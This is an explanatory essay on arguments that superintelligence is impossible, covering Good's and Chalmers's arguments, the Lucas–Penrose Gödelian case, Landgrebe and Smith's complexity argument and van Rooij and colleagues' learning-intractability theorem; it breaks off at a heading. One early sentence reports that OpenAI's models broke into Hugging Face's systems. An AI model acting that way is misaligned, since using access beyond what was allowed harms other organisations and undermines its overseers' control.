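# Claims that superintelligence cannot be achieved: the arguments, the disputed demonstrations and the forecasts

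## What is being denied

Superintelligence is usually defined as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Several technology companies now say that they are close to building an artificial intelligence (AI) of this kind, and Meta has named a division after it. Some researchers reply that no machine could ever reach that level. Others hold only that today's methods will not get there, or that nobody has yet shown that they will. "Superintelligence is not coming" can mean any of these things, though the arguments for them have little in common.

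The dispute reached the general press in July 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk had made the same claim as Altman a few weeks before, and in May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called such talk "made up".

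Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, answered in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that none of these executives had said what they meant. He then tried the definitions he could find. If the word means technology beyond human control, people can still switch the systems off. If it means that humans merge with machines through brain implants, they plainly have not. If it means a machine better than the best human experts, he found the idea "laughable", because by his own count current AI could do no more than two of the ten expert-level tasks he had once listed for a bet. He also pointed to companies that had cut staff because of AI and then quietly rehired. The rehiring is fair evidence that AI had not replaced those employees, but much weaker evidence about whether AI was speeding up AI research, which could happen inside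 a few laboratories while other companies kept hiring.

His complaint about definitions is well founded. ABC News explained Altman's singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* added that AI must first surpass human intelligence. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) defined it only as progress that people can no longer reliably predict or control, and warned that Altman had not claimed AI had reached human level. Altman himself described an exponential curve with no single tipping point, in remarks that The Indian Express quoted in *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. Without such a point, the claim that the singularity has arrived is hard to confirm or refute.

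### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions differ on which people it must match. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set the bar for what he called simply "AI" at the average human, whereas Marcus asks for a system as good as the best human. A machine could therefore meet Chalmers's standard without meeting Marcus's.

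Definitions of superintelligence differ in a similar way. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, calling it "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". By that definition, a machine that people still beat at a single skill would not qualify, whereas Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions. Chalmers requires a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Looser usage is also spreading. Common Dreams noted that Donald Trump uses the word as another name for AI in general, and ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduced a November 2026 post in which Musk applied it to an existing system. Under that usage, superintelligence already exists by definition, which leaves no question of whether it can be achieved.

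Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. Using AI in AI research is not enough to qualify. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, pointed out in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since the flint age, and that programmers have long used compilers (programs that translate code for the machine) to write better compilers. Those gains stopped whenever the engineers ran out of ideas. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that speeds up over time and soon leaves human ability far behind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. This is much harder than surpassing one person, because thousands of people working together already achieve what no individual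 could.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, as Muehlhauser (2012) recorded in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. His reasoning takes up only a few sentences, and it comes apart into four steps and a conclusion:

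1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can, and so a better machine than itself, since people designed it.
4. Each better machine can do the same in its turn.
5. Therefore an intelligence explosion will follow, and human intelligence will fall far behind.

Good's definition guarantees the step from 2 to 3 but not step 4, because even for a machine that designs better than people, the next design may be much harder. Good wrote that step 4 would "unquestionably" follow, and critics have disputed this ever since. He also thought it more probable than not that people would build the machine within the twentieth century, as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. That forecast failed, which counts against his sense of timing but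 not against his argument. He did not promise a good outcome either. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes this condition, but many quotations omit it.

Chalmers restated the argument so that an opponent must say which part is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence.

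1. *Equivalence premise.* There will be AI, before long.
2. *Extension premise.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. *Amplification premise.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++, before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so the argument allows far more time than Altman or Musk do. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

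Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will learn to emulate it, and a good enough emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reject the equivalence premise, arguing that the mind does something no computing machine can. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the premise could be true even if John Searle is right that a perfect emulation might understand nothing.

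Whether the extension premise holds depends on how AI is created. Human reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can adjust it to produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter than the original. Learning algorithms seem different, because developers can usually improve the algorithm or run it for longer. Someone who accepts AI but rejects AI+ has to claim that human intelligence is at or near a ceiling, or that human ingenuity can produce an intelligence equal to our own but none greater.

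Chalmers thinks the amplification premise is the most promising one to resist. It rests on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without proportionality, systems could keep improving themselves without an intelligence explosion. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never exceeds about 1.21 times the starting level.

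Speed is a separate matter. If AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of the hardware they run on, the doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings in practice, as Chalmers says, but perhaps only after speeds had gone far past the human level.

Calling one system more intelligent than another assumes that there is something to measure. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney deny this. In a comment reported by The Week, they say there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are climbing. Chalmers had anticipated this objection with a version of the argument that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity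 and the abilities people care about. The explosion fails if either is missing or if a defeater prevents it. Chalmers thought defeaters were the most serious obstacle, in particular the possibility that people or machines might choose not to continue.

### How present systems are made

Neither Good nor Chalmers said which technique would produce superintelligence, though Good guessed at "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's dispute is mostly about language models, which are artificial neural networks, mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training begins with random parameters. A program feeds the model text from books, websites and computer code, compares the model's prediction with the token that follows, and shifts the parameters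 slightly to make the right token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

Developers then train it further. They show it examples of good answers. They also have it attempt tasks many times and score the attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from a verifier, a mechanism outside the model, such as a test suite or proof checker, that determines whether an output is right. When somebody uses the finished model, it produces a token, adds it to the text and predicts the next one. Its parameters normally don't change, so it retains nothing from the exchange unless other software stores the text and feeds it back in. Bostrom was describing this limitation when he said, also in The Week, that working with current AI is like working with a brilliant recruit for whom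 it is "always their first day at the job".

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Scaling means improving AI by increasing model size, training data and compute. A harness is the software that turns a model into a working system by adding tools, memory, instructions and retries. If the harness lets the model act over many steps, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing what to do next, developers call the combination an agent.

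A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Live Science describes two: ARC-AGI, whose puzzles require skills the system has not practised, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has about 2,500 doctoral-level questions. A score reflects both the model and its harness. An exam with a human answer key has a top mark, so a perfect score shows that a system has matched the key but not how far it could surpass the people who wrote it.

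### Four strengths of denial

| Denial | What it claims | What would establish it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | No machine of any design could be superintelligent, at any cost | A proof that some necessary ability lies beyond every physical machine, or that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level | One superintelligence, or a sound argument that one could exist |
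| Impossible with feasible resources | The machine could exist, but people cannot supply the energy, hardware, data or time | A minimum cost for every possible method, set against a stated budget | One method that fits the budget |
| Impossible by present methods | Language models and their training will not get there at any affordable scale | A necessary ability that these methods cannot produce however far they scale | A superintelligence that these methods produced |
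| Not shown | The evidence to date does not establish that superintelligence has come or is coming | An audit that finds the gap in each piece of evidence | Evidence that meets a standard fixed beforehand |

The human brain is strong evidence against impossibility in principle, but only up to the human level. Above that level, Chalmers says only that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit. The brain also runs on roughly 20 watts, which counts against simple versions of the claim that superintelligence would need too many resources, although evolution took an enormous number of lives to produce the brain. The claim that present methods cannot reach superintelligence is testable only if those methods are listed in advance. Otherwise a sceptic can count each new memory system or training trick as a new method, an enthusiast can count anything with a neural network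 in it as more of the same, and neither can be shown to be wrong.

The denials also affect Chalmers's argument differently. The claim that superintelligence is impossible in principle contradicts one of his premises. The claim that resources are too scarce may not, because his conclusion holds only in the absence of defeaters, and he allows that a shortage of resources could be one. The failure of language models would not refute any of his three premises. In 2010 he wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, but he still thought human-level AI more likely than not before 2100.

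If no machine can achieve superintelligence, then no affordable machine or language model can either, but the reverse does not follow. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2% chance that superintelligence is impossible in principle and a 50% chance that present methods will fail, and then learns for certain that they have failed. The 2% rises to 4%, because half of the original probability has been ruled out. The other 96% goes to the view that a different method or a larger budget would succeed. The failure cannot favour impossibility over that view, since it was expected under both. An argument that superintelligence is impossible in principle therefore needs separate evidence about all machines, not just current ones.

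"Not shown" is a claim about the current evidence, so it can be true one month and false the next, and a person can hold it while expecting superintelligence soon. Most of the replies to Altman were of this kind. Robert J. Szczerba, a technology executive whom The Week quotes, found "no evidence" of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Marcus wrote in the same essay that superintelligence may well come some day, but most likely not in this decade, which is a forecast rather than a claim of impossibility. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein went further in November, writing in a post that Common Dreams quotes, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming". Her sentence would fit any of the first three rows of the table, and it doesn't tell readers what would change her mind.

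She was writing amid the reaction to Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who had declared on 22 November 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". Wang's post contradicts the denial about present methods. He wrote that the remaining obstacles to AI greatly surpassing people in every field are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" rather than intelligence (quoted in TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). His main evidence was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had announced two days before and credited in part to its model Claude. He argued that AI research is much less demanding than such a proof, so models will automate it and then improve themselves.

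Chalmers said a proponent must defend this link between capacities. Unlike mathematicians, who can find a proof by reasoning alone, AI researchers have to run experiments, which take compute and time and whose results nobody can work out beforehand. Wang himself lists experimentation as a gap, and if experiments set the pace of research, a cleverer researcher speeds it up by less than Wang's comparison suggests.

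## Whether any computer could match the human mind

Showing that superintelligence is impossible in principle requires identifying an ability that no machine could have. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose believed that, for any given computer, people can recognise mathematical truths that it cannot. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith point to people's everyday ability to hold a conversation or cope with a situation nothing has prepared them for. If either argument worked, it would refute Chalmers's premise that there will be machines as intelligent as an average person, and it would apply to every future computer, however powerful.

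### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are so exact that a computer could check every proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if everything it proves is true. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved.

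He gave every formula and every proof a number, so that claims about what the system can prove become claims about numbers. He then constructed a sentence, G, that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". If the system proved G, it could also confirm by arithmetic that a proof of G exists, and so prove the opposite of G. A consistent system cannot prove both, so G has no proof in the system. Since this is what G states, G is true.

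Alan Turing proved a closely related result about computer programs, and Penrose builds on it. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever. Suppose a procedure A examines a program and its input, and stops only once it has correctly established that the program will run for ever on that input. Every program is given a number, and one of them, number k, takes any number n and applies A to program n with input n. When program k is given its own number, it applies A to program k with input k, which is this same run. If the run ended, A would have established that it never ends, which would be false. So the run never ends, and A never establishes this, although anyone who trusts A can work it out.

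Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The logician Solomon Feferman explains in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* that elementary arithmetic is enough to prove that G is true if and only if the system is consistent. So anyone who knows that G is true is also in a position to know that the system is consistent.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, turned the theorem against the idea that the mind is a machine:

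1. A machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and whatever it can produce as true is a theorem of that system.
2. If the system is consistent and includes arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can see that this sentence is true.
4. So the machine cannot do everything that a human mind can do.
5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so the mind is not a machine.

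An engineer might add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but Lucas answered that this creates a second machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Even a machine programmed to go on adding such sentences for ever is still one definite program, so it has a Gödel sentence too. Turing had objected that a person can beat only one machine at a time. Lucas thought that was enough, because whoever claims that the mind is a machine has to say which machine, and whichever one they name will fail. *Satan stultified* (Lucas, 1968), a later reply to a critic, describes the argument as a recipe for refuting each specific proposal, not a direct proof that the mind is more than a machine.

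Step 3 is the weak one, because Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove that conditional too. To do more than the machine, the human has to know that the system is consistent, and Lucas admitted that there is no absolute proof of this. He offered reasons for confidence instead. An inconsistent system can prove any statement, whereas people don't believe just anything, and they drop a contradiction when they notice one. The second theorem also rules out only a formal proof of consistency from inside the system, so we can still argue for consistency informally.

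But informal confidence has misled mathematicians before. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent. Mathematicians repaired it, as he would expect, but only after they found the contradiction, whereas outdoing the machine requires knowing beforehand that none will be found.

Even a perfectly consistent person might not be able to tell whether a particular machine is consistent. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised this objection to Lucas's argument in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted in 2003). Lucas quotes him as saying that a person's ability to show that a Gödel sentence is true "depends very much on how he is given" the system. Someone given a short list of familiar axioms can consider whether each is true, but someone given a billion unexplained instructions could construct the Gödel sentence by following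 Gödel's method and still have no idea whether it is true. Lucas replied that his opponent must first propose a machine. But a person can coherently believe that the mind is some machine without knowing which, just as a person can believe that a murder has a culprit without knowing who it is. Lucas did accept as "entirely valid" Benacerraf's point that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematics.

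### Penrose's version

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded, more carefully than Lucas, that human mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. He inferred that something in the brain does what no computer can, and that physics will have to change to explain it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam (1995), in his review of *Shadows of the mind*, thought Penrose's careful conclusion was reasonable but his inference from it was a plain mathematical fallacy. The brain might run a sound program that nobody could ever understand well enough to know it was sound. Putnam pictured a program as long as the New York telephone book. Penrose had considered programs simple enough to grasp fully and programs too long to write down, but had overlooked programs that people can write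 down without understanding them. Such programs are now common. Developers can print out every parameter of a neural network but cannot tell from the printout what the network will get right.

Putnam's other objection is that real mathematicians make mistakes and withdraw them. A computer that imitated them would have to be able to retract its claims, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs because it concerns systems in which a proved statement stays proved. If a program can retract claims, an observer may never know which of its current claims will survive, so the surviving claims need not form a list that any formal system could generate. Lucas had maintained that the theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself, but that is true only if definite rules determine, at some definite point, which corrections are final.

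Penrose (1996) answered that individual mistakes don't matter, because he meant the ideal of correct mathematics that people can perceive in principle. He asked how mathematicians could even approach an ideal that lies beyond computation if they were only computers. But computers routinely approach such ideals. Although no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, many programs can decide this correctly for a great many others. And since all mathematicians make mistakes, showing that a machine could match them doesn't require showing that it could match one who never errs.

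He also doubted that natural selection could have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced set theory, which was no use to our ancestors. In his view, selection favoured a general quality of understanding that is not computational. It is plausible that selection favoured general understanding, but it does not follow that this understanding is not computational, because selection could equally have favoured a general learning procedure that also happens to work in set theory.

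Penrose complained that almost all his critics had ignored his best argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the machine's program. Suppose a system F captures every method of proof that people could in principle accept. A mathematician who comes across F reasons: "If I am F, then F is sound, because I trust my own methods. So F′, which is F with the added assumption that I am F, is also sound, and its Gödel sentence is true. I worked this out by assuming that I am F, so F′ should be able to prove it too. But no consistent system proves its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F."

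Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found Penrose's new argument much more interesting than the older one. He objected, as Penrose reports it, that certainty about one's own soundness already leads to a contradiction, whether or not one is a computer. If so, the mathematician should give up the certainty rather than the idea of being F. Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoning covers only statements that some particular computation never ends. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, concluded that the argument seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent, and that the usual restrictions either break the reasoning or bring in further presuppositions.

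Feferman's verdict carries more weight than most because he also considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, yet found that Penrose's reasoning did nothing to support that view. He listed technical errors in the book but did not think they were enough by themselves to defeat its argument. He also recalled that Gödel had concluded from his own theorem in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are problems about whole-number equations that are absolutely unsolvable, even by people. Penrose found the second possibility far-fetched, but neither he nor anyone else has ruled it out.

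Even if Lucas was right, his argument would not rule out superintelligence. He allowed that machines might one day outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question they could not answer "niggling, even trivial". A machine that surpassed people at everything except certifying its own Gödel sentence would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Gödel's theorem also does not limit which famous conjectures a machine can settle, so a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not be evidence against Lucas. He granted that a sufficiently complicated artefact might come to have a mind of its own, but said that we should then stop calling it a machine. Similarly, if the brain exploits undiscovered physics, as Penrose proposes, engineers might in time build a device that exploits it too.

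### An argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith do not rely on Gödel, and they do not think that the mind is anything other than physical. They set out their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and defended it in October 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
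2. A machine with general intelligence would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence.
3. That system, a living organism in its natural and social surroundings, is complex.
4. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
5. So no machine will ever have general intelligence, and superintelligence is impossible too.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term for a system that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no fixed set of possible states. They contrast it with what they call a logic system, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. In their view, faster hardware would not help because a model of the complex system would still be missing.

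The formal core of the argument is the claim that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic system, any set of states that the system never leaves or enters has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the system does not split into separate regions in which it could get stuck. One consequence is that following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time,

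(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞,

where the left side is the average over one history and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. Dice behave in this way: one die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once both average about 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have an expected wealth of about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven is ahead, and a few very large winnings pull up the average.

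The gamble shows that a crowd's average can be a very poor guide to an individual's result, but not that anything resists modelling. The calculation above predicts the results for the crowd and the typical player, as well as the share of winners, and a learning program that watched enough coin tosses could do the same. The two averages also agree for the logarithm of wealth, which falls by about 0.053 a round for the crowd and, in the long run, for nearly every player. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems lack the regularity of this example. Non-ergodicity alone is therefore not the obstacle, and their argument depends on the further claim that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns to learn from.

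### What training can guarantee

They connect all this to machine learning through two quantities. A learning program adjusts a function f so that its output f(x) comes close to the right answer y. A loss function ℓ measures how far off it is. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n examples used in training:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The true risk is the loss to expect on new cases from the distribution D, which gives the probability of every possible pair of x and y:

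R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for (x, y) from D

Developers can measure only a model's empirical risk, which is its average error on the training examples. They hope that this is close to the true risk, which is the expected error on new cases. The mathematical guarantees that the two are close assume that the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution. If the distribution has changed, a low empirical risk does not guarantee a low true risk. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human life always changes in this way, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

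Changing conditions are a familiar cause of failure in machine learning, but they are different from non-ergodicity. A program trained on winter weather and used in summer faces changed conditions even if the climate is perfectly ergodic. Conversely, the gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program trained on one group of players will work on the next. A larger problem with the argument is that the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain. A system may do well in new conditions because something it learned still holds there, and no theorem in the paper excludes this.

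### Two replies from mathematics and physics

Defenders of neural networks sometimes appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer has enough units and each unit applies a function that is not a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem does not show that training would ever find this network, and that it covers only a fixed function on a limited range of inputs, whereas life keeps changing.

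The first half of this answer is right, so no one can deduce artificial general intelligence from the theorem. The second half is weaker, because a fixed function can give changing answers if its input includes what has changed. For example, the rule "read today's news and give the name" can stay the same while the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over the years. The remaining difficulty is learning rules general enough to handle events unlike any before.

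A deeper reply, from physics, is that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this to what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer (a quantum computer, in his version) can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, including a brain.

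Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that a simulation would need the equation governing the brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can obtain these. But they say they do not claim that a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations and starting state are known. This concession means that a machine equal to the brain could exist and that the obstacle is finding out how to build it. Their thesis is still that no machine will ever have general intelligence, but here they defend a claim about what people can find out.

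Their last objection is that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one brain's path through life and could not forecast an open world. The same is true of the person whose brain was simulated. If the simulation coped with an unpredictable world as well as that person did, it would be equally intelligent by any test of behaviour.

### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, where Smith also works, replied to the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The book claims that no mathematics could ever model complex systems adequately, but Rapaport argued that it shows, at most, that no mathematics known today can. The book compares its claim with Turing's proof that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop. Turing's proof derives a contradiction, and Rapaport found nothing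 like it in the book. To support its claim about future mathematics, the book cites the opinions of leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answered that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

He also rejected the premise that a thinking machine has to copy the brain. He distinguished simulation, which produces the same results by any method, from emulation, which also reproduces how the original gets them. Most AI researchers want only the results. He wrote that Landgrebe and Smith are like someone who proves that no ladder can reach the moon and forgets about rockets. Evolution, which Chalmers cited, is an even better example than rockets, because it worked without a mathematical model of what it produced.

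Rapaport is less convincing on the book's claim that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". He took this to be about how long a computation takes, but it reads more naturally as a point about small errors that grow, as they do in weather forecasting. The better reply is that such errors make prediction unreliable but don't prevent realistic imitation. A weather program can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, but it can produce two months of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine in conversation only has to say something sensible, not predict what a particular person would have said next.

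Landgrebe and Smith agree that people face shifting conditions too, and they define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond suitably to such conditions without preparation. But the brain learned from a limited number of experiences, and they consider it entirely physical. So at least one physical object copes with a non-ergodic world, and non-ergodicity cannot be what rules out a second. People also cope imperfectly. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to have the sort of reliability that only a mathematical proof could give, and Rapaport replied that a car is good enough when it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do.

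The argument's final step, from the impossibility of human-like machines to the impossibility of superintelligence, assumes that anything smarter than people would first have to be like them. Computer programs and mathematical proofs are close to what Landgrebe and Smith call logic systems, which they say mathematics handles well. They also describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. The argument does not exclude a machine that greatly surpasses people in such fields but is very bad at small talk. That machine would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it might still start the kind of self-improvement that Chalmers described, which needs only one capacity that can increase itself.

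### What the book predicted about conversation

Landgrebe and Smith call mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for artificial general intelligence, so conversation is the most direct test of their theory. In passages from their book that Rapaport quotes, they state that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network whose replies would suit any given conversation as a whole. They predict that machines will fail in recognisable ways, for example by answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question or by persistently failing to understand a pun.

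These predictions have proved to be poor descriptions of what chatbots typically do. In July 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably gave replies appropriate to whole conversations, though he denied that it understood them. Current chatbots can usually explain a pun, and they usually respond to a message about an emergency by telling the person to call for help. They still make mistakes that no attentive listener would make. Landgrebe and Smith can point to those mistakes because their claim was about any conversation, so one bad reply is enough to confirm it, but by that standard no human has mastered language either.

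The 2026 paper adds a prediction that tests built from fresh material, kept out of training and constantly renewed, will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since almost any long conversation contains sentences that nobody has written before. A more charitable reading is that performance will collapse on problems of a new kind. The paper cites flaws in coding benchmarks, including leaked answers, and a newer test that used private code to avoid leaks. Leading models solved about 23% of the newer test's tasks when it appeared, against more than 70% for comparable models on the older test, although the new tasks were also longer and harder. A fall of that size supports the paper's doubts about published scores. But if machines could not cope at all with unfamiliar code, the figure should have been close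 to zero.

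## Whether general intelligence is a coherent and learnable target

Landgrebe and Smith argued that nobody can guarantee that a trained system will cope with human life, but they had no theorem that training must fail. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved such a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Unlike Lucas and Penrose, they accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a program could therefore behave as people do. But they argue that finding such a program by learning from examples is infeasible because the search would take an astronomical amount of time.

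Other sceptics say that if intelligence is not a single quantity, it makes little sense to speak of a machine that has more of it than people do.

### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Van Rooij and her colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it, and both are strings of 0s and 1s. The number n is the greatest length of a situation. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people might display in situation s. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

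Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a random situation as a person might. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat chance. The margin can shrink as the situation length n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If there are two possible behaviours, one of them human-like, and n is 100 and d is 2, a program that is right 50.01% of the time is good enough. The engineer does not have to succeed every time, but the probability of success must also shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

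She has other advantages that real engineers lack. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is intractable even for her, it is at least as hard for everyone else.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose one method takes n³ steps for a problem of size n and another takes 2ⁿ. At n = 10, each takes about 1,000 steps. At n = 100, the first takes a million steps and the second about 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the first in a thousandth of a second and the second in about 40 trillion years. According to the theorem, the engineer's problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would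 give fast methods for every problem in the large class NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, though nobody has proved it.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that is already known to be hard:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves the engineer's problem.
2. Take any instance of a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which.
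3. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run M on them.
4. Test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the process many times, and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
6. M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable, so M cannot exist.

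Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They also rule out building a human-like mind piece by piece from separate abilities, because if engineers could learn the pieces and join them quickly, that would itself be a fast way to solve the whole problem.

### The assumption about the data

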